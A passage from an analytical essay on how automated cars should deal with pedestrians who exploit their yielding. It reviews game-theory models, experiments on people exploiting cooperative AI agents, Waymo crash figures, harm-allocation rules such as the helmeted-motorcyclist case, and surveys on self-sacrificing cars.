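But a threat prevents injuries only if people respond to it. Suppose that a fleet has a million encounters with pedestrians a day, and that 100 of those pedestrians step out regardless, because they are small children, are drunk or cannot see the car. If the cars are programmed not to stop 0.4 per cent of the time, they will hit about 146 of these people a year. The cars could have stopped for all of them, and the threat could not have deterred them because they were not trying to exploit the cars.

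Several respondents made this objection on behalf of disabled people. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging through only if the sensors could stop the vehicle before it touched anyone. Disability groups may have little influence on the eventual rules. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), none of the 65 organisations that answered its call for evidence on safety principles was a disability group.

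With a more realistic collision value of 4 million seconds, the cars would need to refuse to stop only once in a million times, and the same fleet would hit someone about every 27 years. That sounds much more acceptable, but the deliberate risk would probably add little. A car that fails to stop once in 100,000 times because of ordinary faults is already ten times as dangerous as the threat requires. If people still step out in front of it, they do not believe it is dangerous, and a slightly larger risk will not change their minds unless the company advertises it or the victims appear in the news.

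Camara and Fox themselves call deliberately provoking crashes "undesirable and unethical". They warn that the law might treat a death caused this way as premeditated murder. The intent also weakens the comparison with the risk that people accept from human drivers, which comes mostly from lapses that the law tries to prevent. Here, a company would choose the risk to make people give way.

Moving slowly towards people is easier to defend, because the car can still stop. The consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately touching them. The Freight Transport Association would allow a car to edge through people who were walking but not through people standing still. Even then, the car has to understand the situation, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission gave the example of a group standing around an injured person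 in the road.

The case for deliberate collisions is weak mainly because, in the model, any penalty that outweighs the time saved will make people wait, and a fine does this without injuring anyone. Some respondents proposed making it an offence to obstruct automated vehicles. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, wanted people to remain free to cross where they wish, and a group of public footpath managers noted that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway. These are serious objections to a broad ban on walking in the road, but less serious objections to a penalty for repeatedly blocking cars on purpose.

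### Intruding on personal space

Camara and Fox prefer discomfort as a substitute. People dislike others coming too close, and the anthropologist Edward Hall described a personal zone of 0.45 to 1.2 metres around the body, with an intimate zone inside it. A vehicle could enter these zones when someone refuses to give way, imposing a small penalty often instead of a large one rarely.

Discomfort makes people wait only if it outweighs the time they would save by crossing. To make someone wait 4 seconds, an intrusion must feel as bad as losing more than 4 seconds if the vehicle intrudes every time, or more than 8 if it intrudes half the time. Soni and Fox suggest that discomfort may explain part of the 3-second collision value in their trial. Even if discomfort explained all 3 seconds, intruding every time could deter people only from crossings that save them less than that. A larger or faster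 vehicle might be more unpleasant, but their trial did not measure discomfort separately from the fear of a collision.

Speed is a bigger problem. Camara and Fox define a crash zone, within which a vehicle can no longer stop in time. Its length is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

d = v × t + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the grip of the tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a μ of 0.7, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 6.7 metres. By the time it is 1.2 metres from someone in its path, it can no longer avoid hitting them by braking. To enter the personal zone and still be able to stop, it would have to be going no faster than about 10 km/h, and to enter the intimate zone, about 5 km/h.

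Delivery robots on pavements and cars creeping through a crowd could therefore use discomfort as a substitute, but cars at normal street speeds could not. Even at walking pace, this is safe only if the person doesn't stumble towards the vehicle. Soni and Fox also suggest that some volunteers who got very close to the vehicle may have frozen in surprise, which would keep a pedestrian in a car's path.

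The burden would also fall unevenly. People who cannot see the vehicle coming get no warning, so it would frighten them without having had a chance to deter them. Camara and Fox consider it legally unclear whether a machine may deliberately make the public uncomfortable. They also mention horns and water jets, which some respondents to the law commissions suggested too. An audible warning seems the mildest of these, since it signals that the vehicle is about to move and barely inconveniences those who step aside. But deaf people would not hear it, and people who know that the car will stop anyway can easily ignore it.

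## Evidence that people change their behaviour

The chicken models predict that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way. Experiments partly support this, since many people treat a cooperative machine worse than a cooperative person. But pedestrians who meet a driverless car are often at least as careful as usual, and published crash figures cannot show whether that is changing.

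### Exploiting a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with almost 2,000 people. Each participant played one game for money, against either another person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people did in the same game, so its record gave participants no reason to treat it differently from a person.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner.

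| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (second player)** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people, so distrust does not explain the difference. They also did not seem to care much about beating the machine. In the stag hunt, where beating it would have lost them points, they cooperated with it almost as often as with people. In the ninth experiment, the other player took a risk to do the participant a favour. Of the participants who received the favour, 43 per cent returned it when the other player was a person, but only 22 per cent did when it was the AI. Those who kept everything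 felt less guilty about exploiting the AI than about exploiting a person.

This is a different reason to exploit automated cars from the one in Millard-Ball's model, where pedestrians step out because they are sure the car will stop. The participants in these games were no surer of the AI than of a person, but they seem to have had fewer scruples about taking advantage of it. If pedestrians feel the same way, they might step out in front of automated cars even if those cars yield no more reliably than human drivers.

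The chicken game is the closest of these to crossing a road, but its stakes were tiny. A player who went ahead got 100 points if the other yielded and nothing if neither did. A player who yielded got 70 points if the other yielded too, and 20 otherwise. If q is the chance that the other player yields, going ahead is better when

100q > 70q + 20(1 − q), which means q > 40 per cent

In the game, a player who "collided" ended up 20 points, or 40 cents, worse off than one who yielded. The result shows that people will take advantage of a machine when they lose little by being wrong. A pedestrian facing a serious injury would need to be almost certain that the car would stop before stepping out.

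The chicken result is also less secure than the trust result, because it passed a one-sided statistical test but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided one. Karpus and colleagues later repeated both games with different descriptions of the AI. Participants again exploited it in the trust game, but more of them cooperated in chicken. The researchers attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

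In some of the repeated games, the AI earned money for the institution it represented. None of the games had the AI act for a particular person who would lose out, as a passenger in a blocked taxi would. People might feel guiltier about delaying a passenger than about taking points from software.

### A weaker effect in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with 604 people from the earlier US experiments. As second players in the trust game, 66 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 56 per cent with the AI, a much smaller gap than in the US. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with the AI.

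Among participants who had exploited the AI, the Japanese also reported more guilt than the Americans, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The paper describes the effect as absent in Japan, but its data are not enough to show this. Across both games, 69 per cent of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with the AI. That gap could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the US, although it comes mainly from the trust game. The researchers had expected to find some exploitation in both countries.

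The researchers collected the Japanese data in summer 2021, after the original US experiments and through a different online marketplace, so nationality may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a company that has tested a yielding rule on American streets should not assume that people elsewhere will react to it the same way.

### Driver assistance and turn-taking

An automatic safety rule can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Pairs of drivers approached each other on a single-lane road, and leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75 per cent. Each pair played ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round for arriving quickly, and nothing if they took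 more than 30 seconds.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle. Others had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Both drivers in a pair had the same system and knew it. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

| Assistance | Rounds in which one driver gave way (no messages) | Rounds with turn-taking (no messages) | Rounds with turn-taking (messages) |
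|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| **Automatic braking** | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| **Automatic steering** | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to sort out who should go first, while automatic steering removed the need to. Let b be a driver's earnings on a clear road, c the cost of swerving by hand and c* the cost of an automatic swerve. A driver who swerves by hand earns b − c. A driver who goes straight earns b if the other swerves. If neither swerves, each earns b − c* with automatic steering; without it, they crash and earn nothing. If c* is no greater than c, going straight with automatic steering never earns less than swerving by hand, so a driver who cares only about earnings has no reason to give way.

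With automatic steering, most drivers drove faster, and about 97 per cent of the time they had not swerved before the warning came.

Drivers with automatic steering crashed less often than those without assistance, arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned more than any other group, including pairs who took turns. Losing the habit of turn-taking therefore did no harm while both cars had automatic steering, but it could do harm if drivers carried the new habit over to cars without it. Automatic braking made people more considerate but did not significantly reduce crashes.

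There is some evidence that people would change their behaviour. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without. They knew the researchers had switched it off, but did not give way noticeably more often afterwards. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the effect would last for days or months.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, ran a similar experiment with 120 pairs, half with robot cars and half with virtual ones. No pair with automatic steering took turns, with or without messages. Without automatic steering, drivers crashed in about 21 per cent of rounds with virtual cars and 11 per cent with real ones. Nobody was in danger, but people seem to have been more careful with physical objects. Much of the research on how pedestrians behave near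 automated cars uses virtual reality, so it may overstate their willingness to take risks.

### Bold and cautious pedestrians

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people crossed more boldly in front of automated cars. The 36 participants had to deliver pizzas across a busy virtual street. In each trial, a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, and participants could step out in front of the next car or wait for the rest to pass. Automated cars always stopped, but human drivers stopped only half the time when the participant signalled to them and never otherwise.

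Participants stepped out in 71.4 per cent of trials with an automated car and 57.4 per cent of trials with a human driver. The researchers also compared the two kinds of car when the risk was equal because the human driver had agreed to stop. They concluded that most of the difference came from the automated car's lower risk and little from automation itself. This finding supports Millard-Ball's explanation more than the one based on guilt. Participants were less likely to step out in front of either kind of car when they saw a police officer nearby.

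Participants had practised crossing in front of an automated car before the experiment, so they knew how it would react. They believed that "dying" would end the game and cost them a small bonus. The experiment shows what people may do when they know the rule and have little to lose.

Surveys also suggest that people change their behaviour. *Wait or cross?*, a 2026 paper on pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people said they were more likely to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles and considered such crossings less risky. People may not do what they say in a questionnaire, especially if they have never encountered such a vehicle.

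Other virtual-reality experiments found that people were more cautious around automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues describe one with 180 participants that linked automated vehicles to longer waits before crossing. In another, people hesitated more in front of automated cars in some conditions, but relied mainly on how the cars moved.

Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, recorded 540 crossings by 30 people in virtual reality. The gaps people accepted and their walking speeds were similar to published figures for real pedestrians and human-driven cars. But all the simulated traffic was automated, so virtual reality could have made people bolder while automated cars made them more cautious, and the two effects could have cancelled out. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*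 (2025) appears to cite this experiment as an observation of real-world behaviour, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues made a real car seem driverless by hiding the driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, people crossed in front of it much as they would in front of an ordinary car.

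*Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes an experiment in a parking garage in Gothenburg, where participants met a vehicle 17 times in about 20 minutes. The vehicle looked automated in some encounters and conventional in others. Jayaraman and colleagues report that people felt less comfortable crossing when the vehicle looked automated. Someone who feels uneasy may still cross, so this finding does not show that people changed their behaviour.

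The most recent evidence comes from recordings of street traffic in six US cities. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, selected dangerous encounters between pedestrians and vehicles from these recordings. They trained one model of pedestrian behaviour on encounters with the automated car that made the recordings, and another on encounters with human-driven cars. In the many new encounters that the models generated, pedestrians yielded to the automated car more often than to human-driven cars and had fewer conflicts with it. They also reacted to it sooner and crossed more slowly in front of it.

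The difference in yielding comes from simulated pedestrians, although the models were trained on data from real ones. The automated car also had conspicuous sensors and may have driven differently from the cars around it. Pedestrians might have reacted to either without knowing it was automated.

### Whether caution wears off

Whether people knew how the car would behave could explain much of this disagreement. Pedestrians in the ghost-driver study had no way of knowing, and they crossed as usual. Şahin and colleagues' participants had learned that automated cars always stop, and they took advantage of it. If this explanation is right, pedestrians should become bolder as robotaxis become common.

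But these studies also differed in other ways. Şahin and colleagues rewarded people for crossing quickly, while passers-by on a street may have been in no hurry. People may also remain wary of driverless cars, however often they meet them, because they can't make eye contact with a driver. And more experience could make people more cautious if some cars fail to stop, as many did in Ionescu's account of the San Francisco crosswalk dispute.

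To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people as they get used to automated cars. None of these studies followed anyone for longer than a single session. Even the volunteers in Soni and Fox's trial, who each crossed 20 times at one to two minutes per crossing, had less than an hour's experience with the vehicle. In 2022, Şahin and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet studied the long-term effects of defensive driving on pedestrians.

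### What robotaxi crashes show

Robotaxis have now driven far enough that their injury crashes can be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in those areas. Its human benchmark comes from police records, adjusted for where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes.

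| Crashes causing any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With pedestrians** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **With cyclists** | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| **Front-to-rear, between vehicles** | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| **All types** | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The comparison is imperfect because estimates of unreported crashes are uncertain and, as analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. But these problems would have to be very large to account for a 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. Even if pedestrians have become bolder around Waymo's cars, there have so far been far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused.

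We can't tell from the figures whether pedestrians have become bolder. If twice as many people step out and the car stops for all of them, the number of pedestrian injuries stays the same. More sudden stops could harm people in the cars behind, though. Of the crash types in the table, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. Even so, Waymo had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as human drivers would have had, so any extra risk from sudden stops has not outweighed the other benefits.

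Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these happened at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped, and only six happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The review does not report whether any of those pedestrians stepped out because they expected the car to stop.

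When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In October 2025, one car entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right lane just past an on-ramp. An SUV driver tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. The drivers had to react to a car in an unexpected place, so the crash is weak evidence about whether people learn to exploit a cautious rule.

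### People who obstruct the cars

There is better evidence that some people interfere with automated cars on purpose. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of incidents ranging from rude gestures to pointing a gun, and mention that some companies removed the markings from their test cars to prevent bullying. They also cite a field study in which people deliberately stepped in front of a seemingly driverless car, some out of playful curiosity and others aggressively. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut off a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

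People may behave this way for several reasons. Someone who steps out to save time is responding to the car's yielding rule, and a fine or a more assertive car might deter them. Someone who dislikes robotaxis may attack one regardless of its rule. A curious person may test the car once and lose interest. A count of incidents would mix these groups, and incidents could become more common simply because there are more cars.

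Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are already learning that automated cars will not insist on their right of way. It opens with an imagined pedestrian who walks in front of a Waymo against the signal. The claim may be right, but the article gives no measurements, so it does not show that such crossings have become more common.

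### Reactions to more assertive cars

Waymo has also changed how its cars behave. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do. In December, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) described abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Waymo told Bindley that it wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive", which it said was necessary to expand its service in busy San Francisco.

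This suggests that a very passive rule caused problems for Waymo, but not that people were exploiting it. A car that waits too long to change lanes would hold up traffic even if everyone around it behaved as they would near a human driver.

People can notice a change in the rule without reading an announcement. The man who told Bindley about the Waymo said it had accelerated just after he passed its front, and he correctly concluded from that one encounter that the company had made the cars more aggressive. This is only one anecdote, and he didn't say that he would cross differently in future.

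### A child between stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She reported minor injuries, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

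Nothing in this account suggests that the girl was counting on the car to stop. She came out from between two vehicles, and there is no sign that she had seen the Waymo, let alone recognised it as automated. If she had not seen it, neither the threat of a collision nor a fine would have deterred her.

A lower speed might have helped. According to Understanding AI, Waymo says the car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit her, and that a human driver would not have braked as quickly. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the collision happened only 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, while parents were dropping off their children.

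With the reaction time of 0.2 seconds and grip of 0.7 assumed earlier for the crash zone, a car slowing from 17 to 6 mph covers about 5.2 metres, while a car starting at 15 mph stops completely in about 4.6 metres. This illustrates how a small change in speed can protect someone who does not react to the car at all. It does not prove that the car would have stopped in time, because the real values may have been different.

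### How to measure adaptation on real streets

Researchers could look for adaptation by comparing how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same distance and speed. They would have to repeat the comparison over months, and include a similar city without robotaxis. Suppose that they got these results:

| Share of waiting pedestrians who step out | First month | A year later | Change (percentage points) |
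|---|---|---|---|
| **City with robotaxis: robotaxi approaching** | 8% | 20% | +12 |
| **City with robotaxis: human driver approaching** | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| **City without robotaxis: human driver approaching** | 10% | 11% | +1 |

If the two cities would otherwise have followed the same trend, 1 point of each increase would have happened without robotaxis. On that assumption, robotaxis have made people bolder by 11 points in front of robotaxis and by 2 points in front of human drivers. The smaller change could cause more injuries, because human drivers are less likely than robotaxis to stop.

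The comparison city matters because jaywalking laws are changing too. Changing Lanes notes that California and Denver decriminalised jaywalking in 2023 and New York City did so in 2024. A rise in jaywalking in San Francisco might therefore reflect the law, the robotaxis or both.

Software updates create a similar problem, since people may cross differently in response to the cars' new driving. But updates could also help researchers detect learning. Pedestrians who respond only to a car's movements should change their behaviour as soon as the update arrives, whereas some of those who rely on what they have learned about the cars should keep acting on the old rule for a while. Following the same people would show whether individuals had changed or a different mix of people was using the street.

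None of the published evidence described here includes such a comparison. Waymo's safety figures cover crashes but not how often people step out in front of its cars or make them brake hard. The cars' sensors detect these encounters every day, so the company could probably do much of the comparison itself.

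## Incentives created by the weights

A harm-allocation rule can influence people before they encounter a car. If it makes some people safer than others because of what they wear, what they drive or how they cross the road, it gives the others a reason to join the favoured group. How strong that reason is depends on how much the rule changes a person's total risk and whether they know about the rule.

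### The two motorcyclists

Suppose an automated car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. Goodall pointed out that a car that minimises harm will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, because the car targets the rider who took the precaution. Lim and Taeihagh warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (2019) that such a rule could also create "false incentives" to ride without a helmet.

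Suppose a collision causes a harm of 0.8 to a rider without a helmet and 0.4 to a rider with one. The table shows each rider's risk when the car has to hit one of them.

| The car's rule | Rider with a helmet | Rider without a helmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimise harm** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Choose at random** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Spare the rider with the helmet** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

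But riders also need helmets in every other collision. If a rider has a 1 per cent chance of being hit in a year of ordinary traffic, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 without a helmet and 0.004 with one. Let g be the extra chance of being hit because cars pick out helmeted riders. The helmet stops paying when

(0.01 + g) × 0.4 > 0.008, which means g > 1 per cent

Wearing a helmet would have to double a rider's chance of being hit to cancel out its protection, and forced choices between two riders are surely much too rare for that. If each rider has a 1 per cent chance of being hit in a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of facing such a choice, wearing the helmet raises the chance of being hit to at most 1.001 per cent and still cuts the rider's risk of harm almost in half.

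A rider who did this calculation would keep wearing the helmet, but the rule also prevents very little harm. Among a million such riders, there would be five forced choices a year, since each involves two people. Compared with choosing at random, always hitting the helmeted rider reduces harm by 0.2 each time, or 1.0 a year in total. Each rider who gives up a helmet adds 0.004 a year. The rule therefore increases total harm if it leads more than 250 of the million riders to stop wearing helmets, which might happen after a single widely reported crash.

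The unfairness remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. Choosing at random or leaving helmets out of the harm estimate would remove most of it, with very little downside. The Munich planner already ignores helmets, so it would score the two riders the same if helmets were the only difference between them.

Drivers' age and sobriety raise the same problem. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of fatal US crashes, which found that when two similar cars collide, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car that minimised deaths and could detect these differences would hit a young driver rather than an old one, and a sober driver rather than a drunk one. Hitting the young would be unfair but would not change behaviour, because nobody can choose their age, whereas people can choose whether to drink before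 driving.

Among vehicles, Goodall expects a harm-minimising car to hit the one with the better safety rating. The Munich formula includes mass, but in a head-on collision a planner that counts everyone equally has little reason to prefer a heavier or lighter target, because the two vehicles' changes in speed always add up to their closing speed. If a 1,500 kg automated car hits a 2,500 kg SUV at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the SUV's speed changes by 3.75 metres per second and the car's own by 6.25. If it hits a 1,000 kg car instead, the figures are 6 and 4. A selfish planner would hit the small car because its own speed would change less, which gives other people a reason to buy a large one.

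### Deterring people who run into the road

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that their responsibility discount will discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars that they know will stop. For that to work, the discount has to change what the car does. Suppose that braking costs the planner C, and that a person who has stepped out faces a risk of R if the car keeps going. With a discount of r and a weight of 1 on risk, the planner counts only (1 − r)R. The discount changes the decision only if

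C < R < C / (1 − r)

If C is 0.010 and r is 0.5, the car keeps going at risks between 0.010 and 0.020, where it would brake without the discount. Above 0.020 it still brakes. The planner also rejects any trajectory with a predicted collision if it has a valid alternative, so a car with room to stop will stop for someone in its path however large the discount is. Pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model step out because the car has room to stop, so they would have little to fear.

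The discount matters most when the car cannot avoid everyone. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes three men racing home from a party who jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where another man is walking. Kauppinen argues that the driver should not steer towards the pedestrian, because the runners created the danger and the pedestrian did nothing to bring it on himself.

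The Munich formula gives this answer only if the discount, r, is large. Suppose each man faces the same risk R when the vehicle heads towards him, and only the average-risk and responsibility terms count. The weighted risk is then 3(1 − r)R for hitting the three runners and R for hitting the man on the footpath. The planner spares him only if r is above two thirds, so with an r of 0.5 it would swerve into him.

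Kauppinen sets three conditions for holding people responsible: they must have been in a position to know that they might create a dangerous situation, had a reasonable alternative, and acted voluntarily. Marathon runners who follow a misleading sign onto an open road fail the first condition, and people fleeing a terrorist attack fail the second. A young child who runs after a ball would also seem to fail the first, since small children don't understand traffic.

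These people are also hard to deter, for much the same reasons. A penalty can influence only those who know about it and can act differently. Even the men from the party, whom Kauppinen considers responsible, have probably never heard of a responsibility discount. Kauppinen mentions that people would have less reason to avoid creating danger if a moral code ignored responsibility. But people learn a moral code from one another, and few will ever read a car's source code.

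Suppose the discount raises the chance of injury by 25 per cent for everyone who steps out. Injuries among these people will increase unless at least a fifth of them stop stepping out. If nine in ten don't know about the discount or have no real choice, it can deter at most a tenth, so injuries among them will increase. The discount would then have to be justified by the harm it spares bystanders.

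The planner can't easily tell these groups apart, because it judges pedestrians mainly by whether they are somewhere they could legally be. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that carelessness is different from running for one's life, but reply that a car will always have limited information and that engineers should still build ethical considerations into it. Kauppinen thinks people are better at such judgements and suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with people are likely, even though this would probably cause more accidents. Waymo's record of 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians suggests that the increase in injuries would be large.

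Exempting children would require the car to estimate age, which may conflict with the German and European rules against weighing people by personal characteristics. It would be simpler to set r to zero for all pedestrians and forbid the car to swerve onto the pavement. That would protect the man on the pavement without requiring the car to assess the runners.

### Cars that people approve of but don't want to buy

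Kauppinen also holds the passengers of an automated car slightly responsible, because they know that travelling by car can endanger others. If a fault means the car must either hit a sunbather or crash into a ravine with its passenger, Kauppinen would have it crash into the ravine by default, or perhaps four times out of five. This seems fair to the sunbather, but it could discourage people from buying such cars.

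In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in the US. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with explanations.

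When participants imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. Participants in a different survey divided 100 points among several kinds of car. They gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 50 points as a car for other people and 33 as one to buy themselves.

Making the rule compulsory would stop buyers from leaving the sacrifice to others, but most participants opposed such a regulation. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the regulation could therefore cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of automated cars than it would prevent in crashes.

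Even a small delay in adoption could increase total deaths. Suppose that human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year per million cars, automated cars cause 20, and automated cars with the self-sacrificing rule cause 19. Replacing a million human-driven cars then saves 80 lives a year without the rule and 81 with it. The rule increases total deaths if it deters more than one in 81 of the people who would otherwise have bought an automated car.

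People in the surveys disliked the idea, but the surveys didn't measure how many would have refused to buy. Participants judged vivid dilemmas in which the outcomes were certain, years before they could ride in a driverless taxi, and Bonnefon and colleagues said that attitudes might change. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car. Waymo has provided millions of rides, which suggests that many people don't let such rare cases decide how they travel. Approval of the rule in principle may last longer than this dislike. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a later study by Joo and Kim, in which participants again rated cars that minimise total harm as more ethical and better for society than selfish ones.

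Manufacturers have their own reasons to favour the passenger. Lim and Taeihagh point out that manufacturers want sales and customers want safety, so both benefit if the car shifts risk to other people. If private cars did this more than shared ones, people who could not afford a car would bear more of the risk. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could hide the preference in a neural network, where it might be detected only through years of crash statistics.

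### The ethical knob

Instead of imposing one rule, a manufacturer could let passengers choose. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a dial that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The passenger's life gets a weight of x, between 0 and 1, and another person's life gets 1 − x. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and driving on would kill the other person with probability q, the car swerves when

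x × p < (1 − x) × q

In the example, x is 0.6, p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, so the two sides of the inequality are 0.30 and 0.36, and the car swerves. If q is 0.7, the right side falls to 0.28 and the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve. If x is 0.99, the car would kill someone for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent chance of death.

The knob would also move legal responsibility from the manufacturer to the passenger. The law sometimes excuses people who harm others to save themselves from serious danger. Contissa and colleagues argue that this defence could cover a passenger, but is less likely to cover a programmer whose own life is not at stake. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and lawmakers or courts would have to limit how strongly a setting can favour the passenger. The EU regulation of 2022 already appears to rule out the egoistic half of the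 knob's range for fully automated vehicles.

Gogoll and Müller, whose 2016 paper Contissa and colleagues discuss, prefer a single compulsory setting because letting individuals choose would lead to results that society does not want. Suppose an egoistic setting lowers a person's own risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to everyone else by 3 units in total. Each person gains by choosing it, but if everyone does, each person's risk falls by 1 unit because of their own setting and rises by 3 because of other people's.

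Insurance could correct this. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, and a premium that reflected all 3 units would make the setting cost more than it is worth to the passenger. Suppose a car at the 0.99 setting meets the dilemma above once in a million years of driving, and each death costs the insurer $10 million. The setting would add about $10 a year to the premium. A passenger who also valued their own life at $10 million would be paying that for protection worth about 20 cents. Some buyers might still choose the setting because they are frightened or too rich to notice the charge.

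### When safety makes people less careful

People may also take less care because they feel safer, an effect called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this effect had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety devices in US cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. Some of the data suggested that deaths had fallen among car occupants and risen among pedestrians, which would be expected if better-protected drivers had become more reckless.

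Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Cancelling the whole benefit would also take a large change in behaviour. In the helmet example, riders would have to crash twice as often. If they crashed 30 per cent more often, their yearly risk would be 0.0052, still 35 per cent lower than without a helmet.

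The same calculation applies to pedestrians around Waymo's cars. If injury crashes rise in proportion to risky crossings, pedestrians would have to cross riskily in front of these cars about 13 times as often to cancel the cars' advantage over human drivers, assuming they stayed as careful as before around everyone else.

### Liability when both sides can take care

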